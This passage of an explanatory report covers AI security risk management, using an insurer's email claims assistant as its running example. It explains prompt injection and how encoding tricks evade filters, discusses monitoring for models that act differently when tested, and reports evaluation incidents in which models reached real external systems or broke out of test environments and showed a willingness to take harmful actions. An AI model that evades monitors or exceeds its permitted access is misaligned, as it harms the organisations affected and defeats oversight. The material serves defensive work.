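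Event logging is a typical hybrid control for the claims assistant. The supplier can log the requests that reach its servers, but only the insurer can record which email led to which policy lookup and reply. The insurer would therefore need its own log to trace an injection.

How the parties divide responsibility for a control depends on who runs the model. The table shows this division for five controls for the claims assistant under each of OWASP's three delivery models.

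| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded model on the insurer's machines | Model that the insurer trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Supplier: access to its servers and the model. Insurer: what the assistant can open and send | Insurer: both parts | Insurer: both parts, and who can change the training data |
| Event logging | Supplier: its servers. Insurer: emails, lookups and replies | Insurer: everything | Insurer: everything, including training runs |
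| Fixing known flaws | Supplier: model and servers. Insurer: its own application | Insurer: servers and application. The model's maker: new versions, if it releases any | Insurer: everything, including retraining the model |
| Protecting stored data | Supplier: any emails it keeps. Insurer: its own logs and records | Insurer | Insurer, including training data and model files |
| Checking inputs | Supplier: any filters in its service. Insurer: its own checks | Insurer | Insurer |

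In all three arrangements, the insurer decides what the assistant can open and send. A more careful supplier can't reduce the harm from an account with access to every policy, because the insurer created that account.

Hybrid controls often fail because each side thinks the other has dealt with them. To prevent this, OWASP recommends agreeing a responsibility matrix with the provider, a table showing who does what for each control. Data retention is worth adding early. OWASP notes that some providers let customers opt out of logging, but only with certain licences. If the insurer buys the wrong licence or never changes the setting, the provider may keep customers' medical details.

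The wording of a contract can also mislead. According to OWASP, a supplier's "private instance" may be only a private connection to a model on the supplier's own servers. A supplier may be unable to keep even a clear promise to delete data. OWASP notes that OpenAI had to retain its logs for a time because of litigation in the US. The insurer can guard against that by removing details the model doesn't need from each email before sending it to the supplier.

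### One baseline for every system, or controls chosen by risk

Security managers disagree about whether to apply the same fixed set of controls to every AI system or let each system's owner choose controls after assessing its risks.

The best argument for a fixed baseline is that it protects a system even when the risk assessment is wrong, which it often is. If the insurer found one hidden instruction in a month of email, its expected loss could be anywhere from 3,000 to 670,000 euros a year, so choosing controls by that estimate would be close to guessing. Owners also forget permissions, and an owner who pays for controls out of her own budget has a reason to rate her risks as low.

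Baselines can also take little work to apply. The insurer can protect most of its 91 AI uses at once by requiring a second proof of identity at login, such as a code on a phone. A baseline also makes it harder for an attacker to get in through a minor chatbot that nobody thought worth assessing.

One reason to choose controls by risk is that it saves effort. If the insurer considered all 100 of SAFE-AI's controls for all 91 uses, it would have to make 9,100 decisions, which would take about 190 working days at ten minutes each. Much of that time would go on low-risk tools, such as a chatbot that writes advertising slogans, and staff would probably give the last thousand decisions very little thought. In an endorsement on OWASP's site, Dimitri van Zantvliet, head of cybersecurity at Dutch Railways, praises OWASP for sparing engineers "irrelevant checklists".

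A system can also meet every item in a baseline and still be unsafe. The insurer could have a written security policy on least privilege, review it every year and still let the claims assistant open every insurance policy, because the people who wrote the security policy thought it needed that access. A general list wouldn't identify the risk that a customer could plant an instruction for the assistant in the "preferred name" field on the insurer's website.

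It makes sense to require a control everywhere if the organisation can run it once for all systems or if it costs little per system. Examples are login checks, logging, an inventory entry and a ban on keeping passwords in prompts. Controls that are expensive, or that depend on what a system can do, are better chosen according to each system's risk. The insurer would waste money paying someone to approve every advertising slogan, but paying someone to approve the claims assistant's messages may be worth it.

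NIST's overlays should combine the two, because NIST assumes that an organisation already has the moderate baseline and then adapts controls for each use. That is reasonable for a federal department, but less so for the company selling kitchen appliances, which may never have used SP 800-53. NIST has asked for other ways to decide which controls an organisation should already have, and says it will revisit the assumption.

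Kressel and colleagues are less clear about which approach they take. In the main text they describe the 100 controls as potentially affected by AI, but in the appendix they say that security plans for AI systems should include them. The main text is the better guide, since an organisation can consider all 100 controls and record why it doesn't need 30 of them.

### Why filters are not enough against prompt injection

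The obvious purchase for the claims assistant is a filter that checks each email for hidden instructions before the model reads it. *Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.3* (Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), published through the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, describes protections that search for particular words, others that come with the supplier's service, and others that use a second language model to spot trickery. The guidelines call such measures necessary, but warn organisations not to expect any of them to be infallible.

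Filters miss injections because an instruction can take almost any form. Language models can often read Morse code, less common languages or Base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) without being told to expect it. An attacker can write an instruction in one of these forms that the model can read but the filter doesn't detect. Systems that accept pictures or sound give attackers more places to hide instructions.

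Attackers have already used hidden instructions against real products. Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10* describes a demonstration in which Microsoft's Copilot assistant leaked secrets without its user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025. Wiz also reports that in April 2026 the security company Forcepoint catalogued ten hidden instructions that it had found in actual use, hidden by methods such as invisible web text and white text in PDF files.

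Wiz adds that, in tests, filters haven't stopped attackers who adapt their wording. It sells cloud security software, so it benefits when companies decide a filter isn't enough. OWASP also thinks organisations need more than filters, as do Abugharbia and colleagues, but these two sources aren't independent. Rob van der Veer, who founded and leads OWASP's AI Exchange, contributed to the SANS guidelines, and the two groups aligned their advice.

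A calculation supports the advice even without a measured failure rate. Suppose a filter halves an attacker's chance of success from 5% to 2.5% per email. If the attacker sends 100 emails, worded differently enough that each has an independent chance of success, at least one will succeed 99% of the time without the filter and 92% of the time with it. Sending more emails costs almost nothing. The filter is much more useful if someone reads its alerts and blocks the sender after the first few attempts.

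Permission limits enforced outside the model don't depend on recognising an attack. Abugharbia and colleagues advise organisations not to give the model any information it should never disclose. They also want the document retrieval system to check who may see each document.

OWASP similarly recommends denying access by default and enforcing access rules in the systems around the model. It notes that developers are tempted to put these rules in the model's instructions instead. If the insurer told its assistant to discuss only the sender's own policy, for example, an attacker's email could tell it to ignore that rule.

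Another common mistake is to give an assistant its own broad permissions, which it then uses for anyone who writes to it. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem. An attacker with no access to the policy database can email an assistant that has full access and ask it to look something up. One remedy OWASP suggests is to grant access for only one task. The insurer could have the claims system issue a temporary key for one policy when an email arrives and cancel it once the reply is sent.

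Permissions don't prevent harm done through the actions they allow. An injected instruction could still make the assistant send an abusive reply in the insurer's name or save a false note on the attacker's own policy record. Some senders also need wide access, such as brokers who each handle hundreds of policies. An attacker who took over a broker's mailbox could reach all of that broker's policies.

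### What the claims assistant's controls are worth

The insurer is considering two controls (the figures are invented). An input filter would cost 20,000 euros a year and halve the share of injections that succeed. Having staff approve outgoing messages would cost 50,000 euros a year and cut the loss per successful injection from 200,000 to 20,000 euros, because staff would stop most of the leaks.

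To work out what each is worth, the insurer subtracts the expected loss with the control from the expected loss without it, then subtracts the cost. At the middle estimate of 12 attempts a year and a 5% success rate, the filter would halve the expected loss of 120,000 euros:

120,000 − 60,000 − 20,000 = 40,000 euros a year

With approval, the expected loss would be 12 × 0.05 × 20,000, or 12,000 euros:

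120,000 − 12,000 − 50,000 = 58,000 euros a year

With both, the expected loss would fall to 6,000, but the cost would be 70,000, for a net benefit of 44,000. The next table repeats the calculation for the low and high success rates.

| Net benefit a year, in euros | 1% success (loss of 24,000) | 5% success (loss of 120,000) | 20% success (loss of 480,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | −8,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
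| Approval | −28,400 | 58,000 | 382,000 |
| Both | −47,200 | 44,000 | 386,000 |

No control pays for itself at the low estimate, approval alone is best at the middle estimate, and approval plus the filter is best at the high estimate. The insurer doesn't know which estimate is right, but it can calculate the success rates at which the best choice changes. The filter becomes worthwhile at about 1.7%, approval becomes the better choice at about 3.1%, and adding the filter to approval is worthwhile only above about 16.7%.

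The insurer can tolerate some uncertainty about the success rate, because it needs to know only where the rate falls relative to these thresholds. Its test with 200 injection emails put the rate between about 3% and 9%. Approval is the best choice across almost all of that range, and at the very bottom the filter is better by only a few thousand euros a year. Such a test would be more useful than a long debate about whether the risk is "medium" or "high".

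If the insurer couldn't run the test, it could compare how much it would lose if each choice turned out to be wrong. Choosing only the filter would leave it 166,000 euros a year worse off than the best choice at the high estimate. Approval would leave it at most 28,400 euros a year worse off than the best choice at any of the three estimates, so approval is safer even if the insurer has no idea which estimate is right.

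The calculation also depends on figures that the table holds constant. The filter saves 60,000 euros only if attackers don't respond to it. If they sent twice as many emails, the expected loss would return to 120,000 euros. The figure for approval is based on staff catching the equivalent of nine leaks in ten. People who approve hundreds of harmless messages a day may well start to skim, and if they caught fewer than three leaks in four, the filter would be the better choice at the middle estimate.

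The averages don't show that the filter makes successful injections less likely, while approval makes them less costly. At the middle estimate, the filter would lower the chance of at least one successful injection in a year from 46% to 26%, but each success would still cost 200,000 euros. Approval would leave the chance at 46% but cut the average loss per success to 20,000 euros. A company that couldn't afford a single loss of 200,000 euros might reasonably pay for approval even at the low estimate, much as people buy insurance that costs more than they expect to claim.

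The insurer should also consider limiting the assistant's access to the policy of the customer who wrote in. Each leak would then expose only one policy, and the expected loss at the middle estimate would be 3,000 euros a year. The limit would save 23,400 euros a year at the low estimate and much more at the others. If it costs less than 23,400 euros a year, it's better than the filter, approval or both at all three success rates.

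The limit would also make the other controls much harder to justify. With it, the expected loss would be 12,000 euros a year even at the high estimate, which is less than the cost of the filter alone. An insurer that didn't check the assistant's permissions first, and instead bought the filter and hired staff to approve messages, would be paying 70,000 euros a year mostly to guard against a problem it could have removed. Even with the limit, the insurer might want someone to read some of the messages, since the assistant can also make mistakes without an attacker.

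The head of claims would still have to accept the remaining 3,000 euros a year and the risks this figure leaves out, such as an attacker taking over a broker's mailbox. She should do so in writing and record the assumptions behind the figure: 12 attempts a year, a 5% success rate and access to one policy at a time. If someone later gives the assistant access to more policies, anyone reading the record will know that her acceptance no longer applies.

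## Testing the controls and repeating the assessment

The insurer has limited its claims assistant to the policy of the customer who wrote in, and the head of claims has accepted a remaining risk of 3,000 euros a year. That figure is correct only if the limit works. The insurer can test the limit by questioning the people who run the assistant, attacking the assistant, and watching it in use.

### Asking the people who run it

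An assessor could use SAFE-AI's interview questions to ask an engineer how the limit works, then ask to see the settings that enforce it. Interviews are good for finding exceptions. For example, the engineer might mention that the limit doesn't apply to brokers, which testers would miss if they wrote only as ordinary customers.

People tend to describe a system as they designed it, and they are poor judges of rare failures. A claims manager who has read fifty sensible replies may believe that the assistant never follows instructions hidden in emails, but fifty replies are too few to rule out a failure that happens once in a thousand.

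### Attacking it on purpose

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system to learn how it fails. According to OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, it goes beyond checks of functionality and performance to include stress tests, attacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. OWASP leaves ordinary penetration testing to other guides. The insurer has to arrange both kinds of test, because someone hired to attack the AI system with emails may not test the login page.

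The limit on policies is the easy part to test, because it runs outside the model and gives the same result for the same input. Testers need only a few cases: another customer's policy number, a forged sender, a broker's address, and a lookup while the identity service is down.

The model is harder to test. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report, note that an AI system may behave differently each time it gets the same input. Suppose a malicious email works one time in 20. If a tester sends it ten times, there is about a 60% chance that it fails every time. The tester would need 59 tries for a 95% chance that it works at least once.

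Even a long run of failed attacks leaves some doubt. If 200 different emails all failed, the insurer could be 95% confident that the success rate was below about 1.5%. At exactly 1.5%, an attacker who sent 100 emails would still have a 78% chance of at least one success. The insurer should therefore record the number of tries and successes, because "passed" would be misleading. OWASP says that evaluation describes a system's behaviour but doesn't prove it correct.

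Testers should vary the wording of each test attack as well as repeat it. Sending one email 200 times measures only how reliably the model resists that email, and attackers will write different ones.

Testers should also record, for each email, whether the assistant tried to open the wrong policy and whether any data got out. With the limit in place, no data should leak, but the assistant may still try 5% of the time. If testers counted only leaks, they wouldn't notice the model getting worse, and the insurer would find out only when somebody loosened the limit and data leaked.

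Some models can tell that they are being tested, which Rao and colleagues say raises the suspicion that they act differently in normal use. The insurer can make detection less likely by hiding its test emails among copies of ordinary ones. Testing agents is also difficult because methods for evaluating their security are still evolving, according to OWASP. Finding no problems in an agent with 20 tools is much weaker evidence of security than finding none in an assistant that can do three things.

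### Watching it in use

Monitoring shows how the assistant handles real emails from people the testers didn't anticipate. It can also give the insurer a count of attacks that got past the model, which it lacked when it estimated its risk. Each time the assistant tries to open a policy that doesn't belong to the sender, the database refuses and logs the refusal. The count is the number of these refusals, minus those with innocent causes, such as a customer mistyping a policy number.

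Monitors that judge the text of emails produce far more false alarms. Suppose the assistant handles 2,000 emails a day and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, or about 7,300 a year. If there are 12 real attacks that year and the monitor catches them all, only about one alert in 600 is real, and staff will soon stop reading the alerts carefully.

A log with no incidents doesn't prove that a control works, because there may have been no attacks. Monitoring also misses harm that breaks no rule, such as an abusive reply to a customer who never complains.

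Rao and colleagues also note that logs are often scattered across different systems and that reading them can invade people's privacy. At the insurer, the email server, the policy database and the model supplier would each hold part of the record. If every email kept the same reference number across all three, an investigator could put the parts together. The monitoring log could then hold only the number, the policy requested and the outcome, without customers' medical details.

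Participants in NIST's workshops were also unsure what to do when monitoring finds something unusual. The insurer should decide in advance who may stop the assistant from sending messages, and make sure that person can do it even at weekends.

### NIST's report on monitoring

NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, records gaps, barriers and open questions from three workshops in 2025, with more than 200 participants, and from 87 papers. It sets no requirements and gives no procedure, although its number makes it look like a standard. The literature review stopped at June 2025, so it leaves out newer methods.

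Its six categories of monitoring are probably the most useful part for an organisation:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service stays available and consistent
- human factors: how people interact with the system, and whether it is transparent to them
- security: where attackers could exploit or misuse it
- compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and policies
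- large-scale impacts: its wider effects on people

In many companies, different teams would watch these. An attack can show up first in the figures of a team that doesn't deal with attacks, for instance when a false note on a policy record leads to a complaint about accuracy. The insurer should therefore send alerts from all six to one place.

In the report, the problems that apply to all the categories include a lack of trusted methods, poor visibility into models, rapid change, weak incentives to share information, high costs and a shortage of qualified staff. The only problem Rao and colleagues add specifically for security is the difficulty of detecting a system that behaves deceptively when someone is watching.

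AI 800-4 lists how often to monitor, who should do it and what should trigger a new evaluation as open questions. An organisation can't cite it to justify testing every quarter or every year, and has to work out its own schedule.

### Triggers for a new assessment

OWASP warns that small changes to the model, prompt, document sources, tools, policies or thresholds can invalidate earlier test results. The schedule can start from this warning. OWASP recommends versioning all of these together and retesting after a change. The insurer could give each combination a release number and attach its test results to that number.

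| Change | What it puts in doubt | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Every result that depends on the model's replies | Repeat all the injection tests |
| Reworded system prompt | The same results | Repeat all the injection tests |
| New data source, such as reports from repair shops | The list of people who can get text into the model | Redo the workflow map; write attacks for the new route |
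| New tool | The list of threats and the harm an attack could do | Redo the decision tree and the loss estimate |
| Wider permissions | The risk that the head of claims accepted | Recalculate the loss; ask her to sign again |
| New filter threshold | The share of attacks caught and genuine emails held back | Rerun the filter on both kinds of email |
| An incident, or news of an attack on a similar system | The estimate of likelihood | Try that attack within days |

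Releases should wait until the work is done for every type of change except the one in the last row. The delays will annoy people. If the insurer changed each of its 91 uses of AI once a month, it would face 1,092 reassessments a year, and teams would start to hide small changes. The insurer can avoid this by automating the injection tests and doing the slower work only for new data, tools and permissions.

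The supplier may also change a hosted model without telling anyone. The insurer can ask to stay on a fixed version and can run 100 test emails every night to catch changes. If 5% normally succeed, ten or more will succeed by chance on about ten nights a year. If the rate doubled to 10%, ten or more would succeed on just over half of nights, so the insurer would probably notice within a few days. Smaller changes would take much longer to detect.

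An illustrative schedule for the claims assistant might be:

- every night: the 100 test emails
- every week: someone reads the refused lookups
- every quarter: an engineer compares the assistant's actual permissions with its inventory entry
- every year: outside testers attack the assistant, and the team redoes the whole assessment

If a yearly audit takes place in January and the supplier replaces the model in February, the audit will describe the old version of the assistant until the next one, eleven months later. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 wouldn't solve this problem, since, according to OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls*, the standard doesn't cover continuous validation or model versioning.

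Auditors have the advantage of independence, and they can find out whether people follow the schedule. A good auditor would pick three changes from the assistant's version history and ask for the test results that should go with them.

### When the test itself goes wrong

Tests of AI systems need the same planning as the systems themselves. For example, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that the company's Claude models had gained access to three organisations' real systems during tests of the models' hacking ability.

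One planning fault was that the instructions told the models they had no internet access but set no limits on where they could look. Another was that apparently nobody had the job of checking whether the models had access. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other about this, and neither knew that access was available.

The review also came late. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic didn't begin looking until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything.

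Six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic examined were involved, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the fact. Checking a random 1% of those runs would give a 6% chance of including any of the six, and checking 10% would give a 47% chance. Sampling works well for estimating how often a common failure happens, but an organisation that wants to catch a rare and serious one has to screen every run automatically.

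Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since built a monitor for its own tests that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, state the scope in every prompt and monitor runs as they happen. The prompt should state the scope as an instruction ("You should not access the internet"), because a claim about the environment may be false.

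Better planning would probably have prevented these incidents, but poor planning doesn't fully explain them. In July, Anthropic considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what people intend). In August it still described a failure of operational security, but also reported two alignment problems, one of them a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. These are the company's own accounts. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* noted that OpenAI had already published an independent review of its incident, carried out by METR, which evaluates AI models, while Anthropic was still planning one.

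The insurer's tests are much less dangerous, but they could go wrong in the same way. If the test copy of the claims assistant can send real email, a successful attack might reach a real customer. The copy should contain only invented policies and deliver mail only to the testers. The contract with any outside testers should name the person who checks both conditions before each run.

### Grading the whole programme

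Boards usually want to know how the company is doing overall, and test results for one assistant don't show that. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) grades the security programme that protects a company's use of AI. It has twelve categories, such as governance, security monitoring, data security and incident response, and five levels: Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Capable and Efficient. At Initial, a company has no security measures specific to AI. At Efficient, its programme is automated and keeps improving.

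Each category has one to three indicators for every level above the lowest, with notes on the evidence an assessor should look for, such as logs, settings or training records. Each indicator also lists the kinds of deployment it applies to, so a company that only uses hosted models can skip the ones meant for companies that run their own.

The Alliance suggests starting with a 30-minute self-assessment. The company then sets targets, such as reaching level 4 in security monitoring within 12 months, checks itself against the indicators and plans how to close the gaps. The Alliance considers it reasonable to reassess yearly, with quarterly checks on the most urgent gaps for larger or higher-risk programmes. It advises most companies not to aim for level 5 in most categories, because the cost is often too high for the reduction in risk. Levels 3 to 4 are a reasonable target for many large companies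 in the core categories, and levels 2 to 3 for smaller companies that are just starting.

As the Alliance says, a maturity level doesn't show whether any particular AI system is secure. The insurer could reach level 4 for managing accounts and access while one forgotten assistant could still open every policy. Anthropic, for example, ran a company-wide effort from early April to strengthen its security and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It later wrote that the effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

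The levels are also approximate, since meeting an indicator means only that a company is likely to be at or near that level. Experts chose the indicators for how well they separate one level from the next, so a higher level reflects their judgement of a good programme, not a measured fall in incidents. Companies may replace indicators with their own equivalents, which makes the model more practical but makes it risky to compare companies' levels.

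Along with the level, the insurer could tell its board how many of its 91 uses of AI have changed since their last security test. If the programme is at level 3 but 40 uses have changed, the board can ask about those 40 next.

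## Comparison with broader AI risk frameworks

The procedures described so far deal with attackers, leaks and similar accidents. An insurer must also consider harms that occur without an attack, such as a model charging some customers unfairly or a chatbot giving wrong advice. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act cover these harms as well as security. Managers often encounter one of these broader documents first, because a client or regulator asks about it, and may assume that following it is enough for security.

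### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. It has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Suppose an insurer uses a model to set health insurance premiums. Under Govern, the insurer names the person responsible for the model and writes the rules that person must follow. Under Map, it works out whom a wrong price could harm. Under Measure, it tests the model, for example by comparing the premiums of similar men and women. Under Manage, it decides whether to correct, restrict or withdraw the model.

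The framework lists security and resilience as one of seven qualities of trustworthy AI; the others include fairness, safety and privacy. Its functions are divided into 72 outcomes, called subcategories. One of these, under the Measure function, is that the organisation evaluates the system's security and resilience and documents the results. A security team learns from this that it should test the system, but not which attacks to try or which controls to buy.

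NIST published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), a preprint that compares the profile with two other documents, counts twelve risk areas and more than 200 suggested actions in it. One area is information security, where NIST describes direct and indirect prompt injection. An organisation still has to decide which actions matter for its own system.

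### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. It has the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001, so a company already certified to that standard can extend its internal audits and management reviews to AI.

The company assesses its AI risks and, where a system could seriously affect people, its effects on them. It then selects from 38 controls grouped under nine objectives, which cover matters such as roles, data, suppliers and the system's life cycle. It records in a Statement of Applicability which controls it uses and why it leaves out the rest. None of the objectives is specifically about security, so the company needs ISO/IEC 27001 or a similar source for that.

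An accredited body can certify the company, typically for three years with an audit each year. The certificate covers how the company manages its AI. An auditor would check that the insurer assesses the risks of its claims assistant and acts on the results, but wouldn't test the assistant by sending it emails with hidden instructions.

### The EU AI Act's cybersecurity duty

The EU AI Act is law, and most of its duties depend on what a system is for. It treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that other EU laws already regulate, such as a medical device, or if its use is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. The insurer's pricing model is therefore high-risk. Its claims assistant probably isn't, even though any stranger can attack it, because answering emails about claims isn't on the list.

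Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the protections must address data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is more specific about attacks than NIST's subcategory or ISO/IEC 42001's objectives, because it names kinds of attack. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) describes all three documents as requiring organisations to assess risk without prescribing how. That is fair for the Act too, because Article 15 doesn't specify a test or a pass mark.

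The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A company that uses the system, called a deployer, has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning people to oversee it. If the insurer built its own pricing model, it would have both sets of duties.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. EU negotiators agreed the amendment in May 2026, and it has been in force since July. Systems for the listed uses now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act's often-quoted 7% applies to banned practices.

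Dhiman reports that the slow arrival of European standards was one stated reason for the delay. These standards are supposed to set how much protection is enough. The European standards bodies are drafting the one for cybersecurity, prEN 18282 ("prEN" marks a draft). Once a standard is final and the EU has listed it in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching duty.

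An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create that presumption. Dhiman says that treating the certificate as evidence of legal compliance is a category error with consequences for liability. A provider preparing for December 2027 can use the draft for ideas, but should expect it to change and keep its own evidence that its protections work.

### A new standard on AI security

ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard specifically on threats to AI systems, was published on 14 October 2026, according to *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). It covers organisations of any size that develop or use AI. It provides information, not requirements, so companies can't be certified against it.

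According to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a commentary on a website about security standards, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection. Each gets about a page on how the attack works, its possible effects, and how to detect and counter it. An annex links the attacks to stages of a system's life and the assets they affect.

IsecT's main criticism of ISO/IEC 27090 is that it concentrates on deliberate attacks and largely disregards accidents, design flaws and insiders. The insurer would need other guidance for an engineer who uses legitimate access to sabotage a model, or an assistant that sends one customer's records to another by mistake. It could still use ISO/IEC 27090 to fill part of the gap in ISO/IEC 42001, which requires risk assessment but doesn't explain the attacks.

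### How they compare with the security procedures

| Document | Harms covered | Detail on security | Binding or certifiable | Help with what to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Harm to people, organisations and society | Low | Neither | Outcomes to achieve, with suggested actions |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Harm to the organisation, individuals and society | Low | Certifiable | A management cycle with regular audits |
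| EU AI Act | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights | Medium; Article 15 names kinds of attack | Binding | Duties and deadlines, but no method |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Attacks on AI systems | High | Neither | Countermeasures for each threat |
| OWASP's AI Exchange | Attacks and leaks | High | Neither | Five steps and a decision tree |
| Singapore's guidelines | Security risks to one system | Medium to high | Neither | Four steps for the system's owner |

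The documents with the most detail on security are not binding, and organisations cannot be certified against them. The AI Act names kinds of attack but not specific protections, and a law that named specific filters or models would soon be out of date.

Voluntary documents can also gain legal weight. Colorado's original AI law recognised NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, although the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) contrasts NIST's voluntary framework, which covers every stage of a system's life, with the binding AI Act, which is more prescriptive about deployment than about earlier stages.

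### Reviews that put numbers on the gaps

Several researchers have tried to measure how well such documents deal with security. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), a preprint, examines three: NIST's framework with its Playbook of suggested actions, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), and the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a voluntary checklist that predates the AI Act.

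Five researchers who did not write the paper read the documents line by line and recorded a "concern" wherever following the text as written could weaken security. For example, the ICO's toolkit suggests but doesn't require mapping how data moves through a system, and NIST's text refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them. The researchers' agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.84 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect.

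Four experts from industry, government and academia then checked a selection of the concerns, mainly the most serious ones. A concern stayed on the list if at least three of them accepted it. The final list had 136 concerns, grouped by cause: under-defined processes, ambiguous specifications, weak data protection, and controls that nobody could enforce.

Each concern received a likelihood from 1 to 5 and a severity from 1 to 4, and the product is its risk score. The four metrics build on these scores:

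- the Risk Severity Index summarises the risk scores of all a document's concerns
- the Compliance-Security Gap Percentage is the share of concerns rated high or extremely high
- the Root Cause Vulnerability Score is each cause's share of the total risk
- the Attack Vector Potential Index combines each cause's share of the risk with its share of the concerns

The table gives the reported results and the gap percentage recalculated from the study's counts of high and extremely high concerns.

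| Document | Concerns | Severity index | Gap as reported | Gap from the counts | Attack index | Average root cause score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | 78 | 10.54 | 69.23% | 62.8% (49 of 78) | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| ALTAI | 28 | 9.21 | 75.00% | 60.7% (17 of 28) | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 10.10 | 80.00% | 63.3% (19 of 30) | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The reported gaps put the ICO's toolkit well behind NIST's framework, but the recalculated gaps for the two are almost identical. The paper's discussion section gives a third figure for NIST, 56.41%, and one of its tables swaps the counts for NIST and ALTAI. The paper defines the 69.23% as the share of problems found in the text that the coders rated as serious, so it doesn't measure how many threats the framework covers. The abstract wrongly describes it as the share of risks that NIST's framework leaves unaddressed.

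The other two metrics are weaker still. Each document's root cause scores are shares that add up to one, so their average depends only on the number of causes. NIST's framework and the ICO's toolkit have concerns from all four causes, so their average is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. ALTAI has concerns from three, so its average is 0.33. Any document with three causes would get this higher figure, but the paper treats it as a sign of concentrated weaknesses.

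The attack index mostly measures how many concerns share one cause. In ALTAI, 19 of 28 concerns come from under-defined processes, 5 from ambiguity and 4 from weak data protection. The sum of the squares of those three shares is 0.51, which matches the reported figure. The same calculation gives 0.29 for NIST and 0.30 for the ICO. A document could therefore score high because of one recurring drafting fault that doesn't help attackers.

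The list of concerns is therefore more useful than the scores. An organisation that relies on NIST's framework could go through the list and write its own definitions wherever the text is vague.

The study's stated limitations include the small panel, the subjective ratings and the lack of any check for concerns the coders missed. It also assesses each document as if an organisation used nothing else. The paper has a reasonable answer to the objection that ALTAI and the ICO's toolkit were never security guides, which is that many organisations use them that way.

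In December 2025, Cisco, which sells network and security products, published *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025). Its coverage table rates MITRE ATLAS, NIST's catalogue of attacks, OWASP's material, other companies' frameworks and Cisco's own framework on seven points: content safety, AI security, lifecycle scope, agents and tools, multiple types of data such as images and sound, supply chain, and unified integration.

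Cisco's framework gets "Yes" on all seven points in the table. Of the 28 ratings in the other four columns, 3 are "Yes", 17 are "Partial" and 8 are "No". The seven points closely match Cisco's design principles for the framework, which include combining attacks with harmful content and covering the whole lifecycle, agents and several types of data. The table would have been less favourable to Cisco if it had included a row for "steps for a system owner", because the framework is mainly a threat catalogue, with 40 attack techniques and 112 variations.

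The individual ratings can still be useful. ATLAS gets "No" for content safety, so the insurer would know to look elsewhere for ways to stop its assistant from sending abusive replies. The table doesn't include NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI Act.

Peer-reviewed comparisons are scarce. *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks* (Ogbanufe and Agrawal, 2026), a short paper for an information-systems conference, matched 52 case studies from ATLAS with OWASP's top ten risks for language-model applications. The agreement was substantial but uneven. Some OWASP categories rarely appeared in the cases, some weaknesses were specific to one type of data, and OWASP's list didn't cover how attackers prepare.

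This supports using ATLAS as a second check after OWASP's decision tree. But a category with few cases isn't necessarily a small risk, since successful attacks can go unnoticed.

### How much a crosswalk depends on its list

A crosswalk matches the items of one framework to those of another, and reviewers often turn the matches into a score. The score depends on the list the reviewer starts with.

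Suppose reviewers check a framework against a list of ten threats. The framework names six, and its general duty to protect the system against manipulation arguably covers three more, including prompt injection. A strict reviewer scores the framework at 60% and a generous one at 90%. If the list instead splits prompt injection into five entries, one each for emails, attachments, web pages, database records and saved notes, the same framework scores 43% (6 of 14) or 93% (13 of 14).

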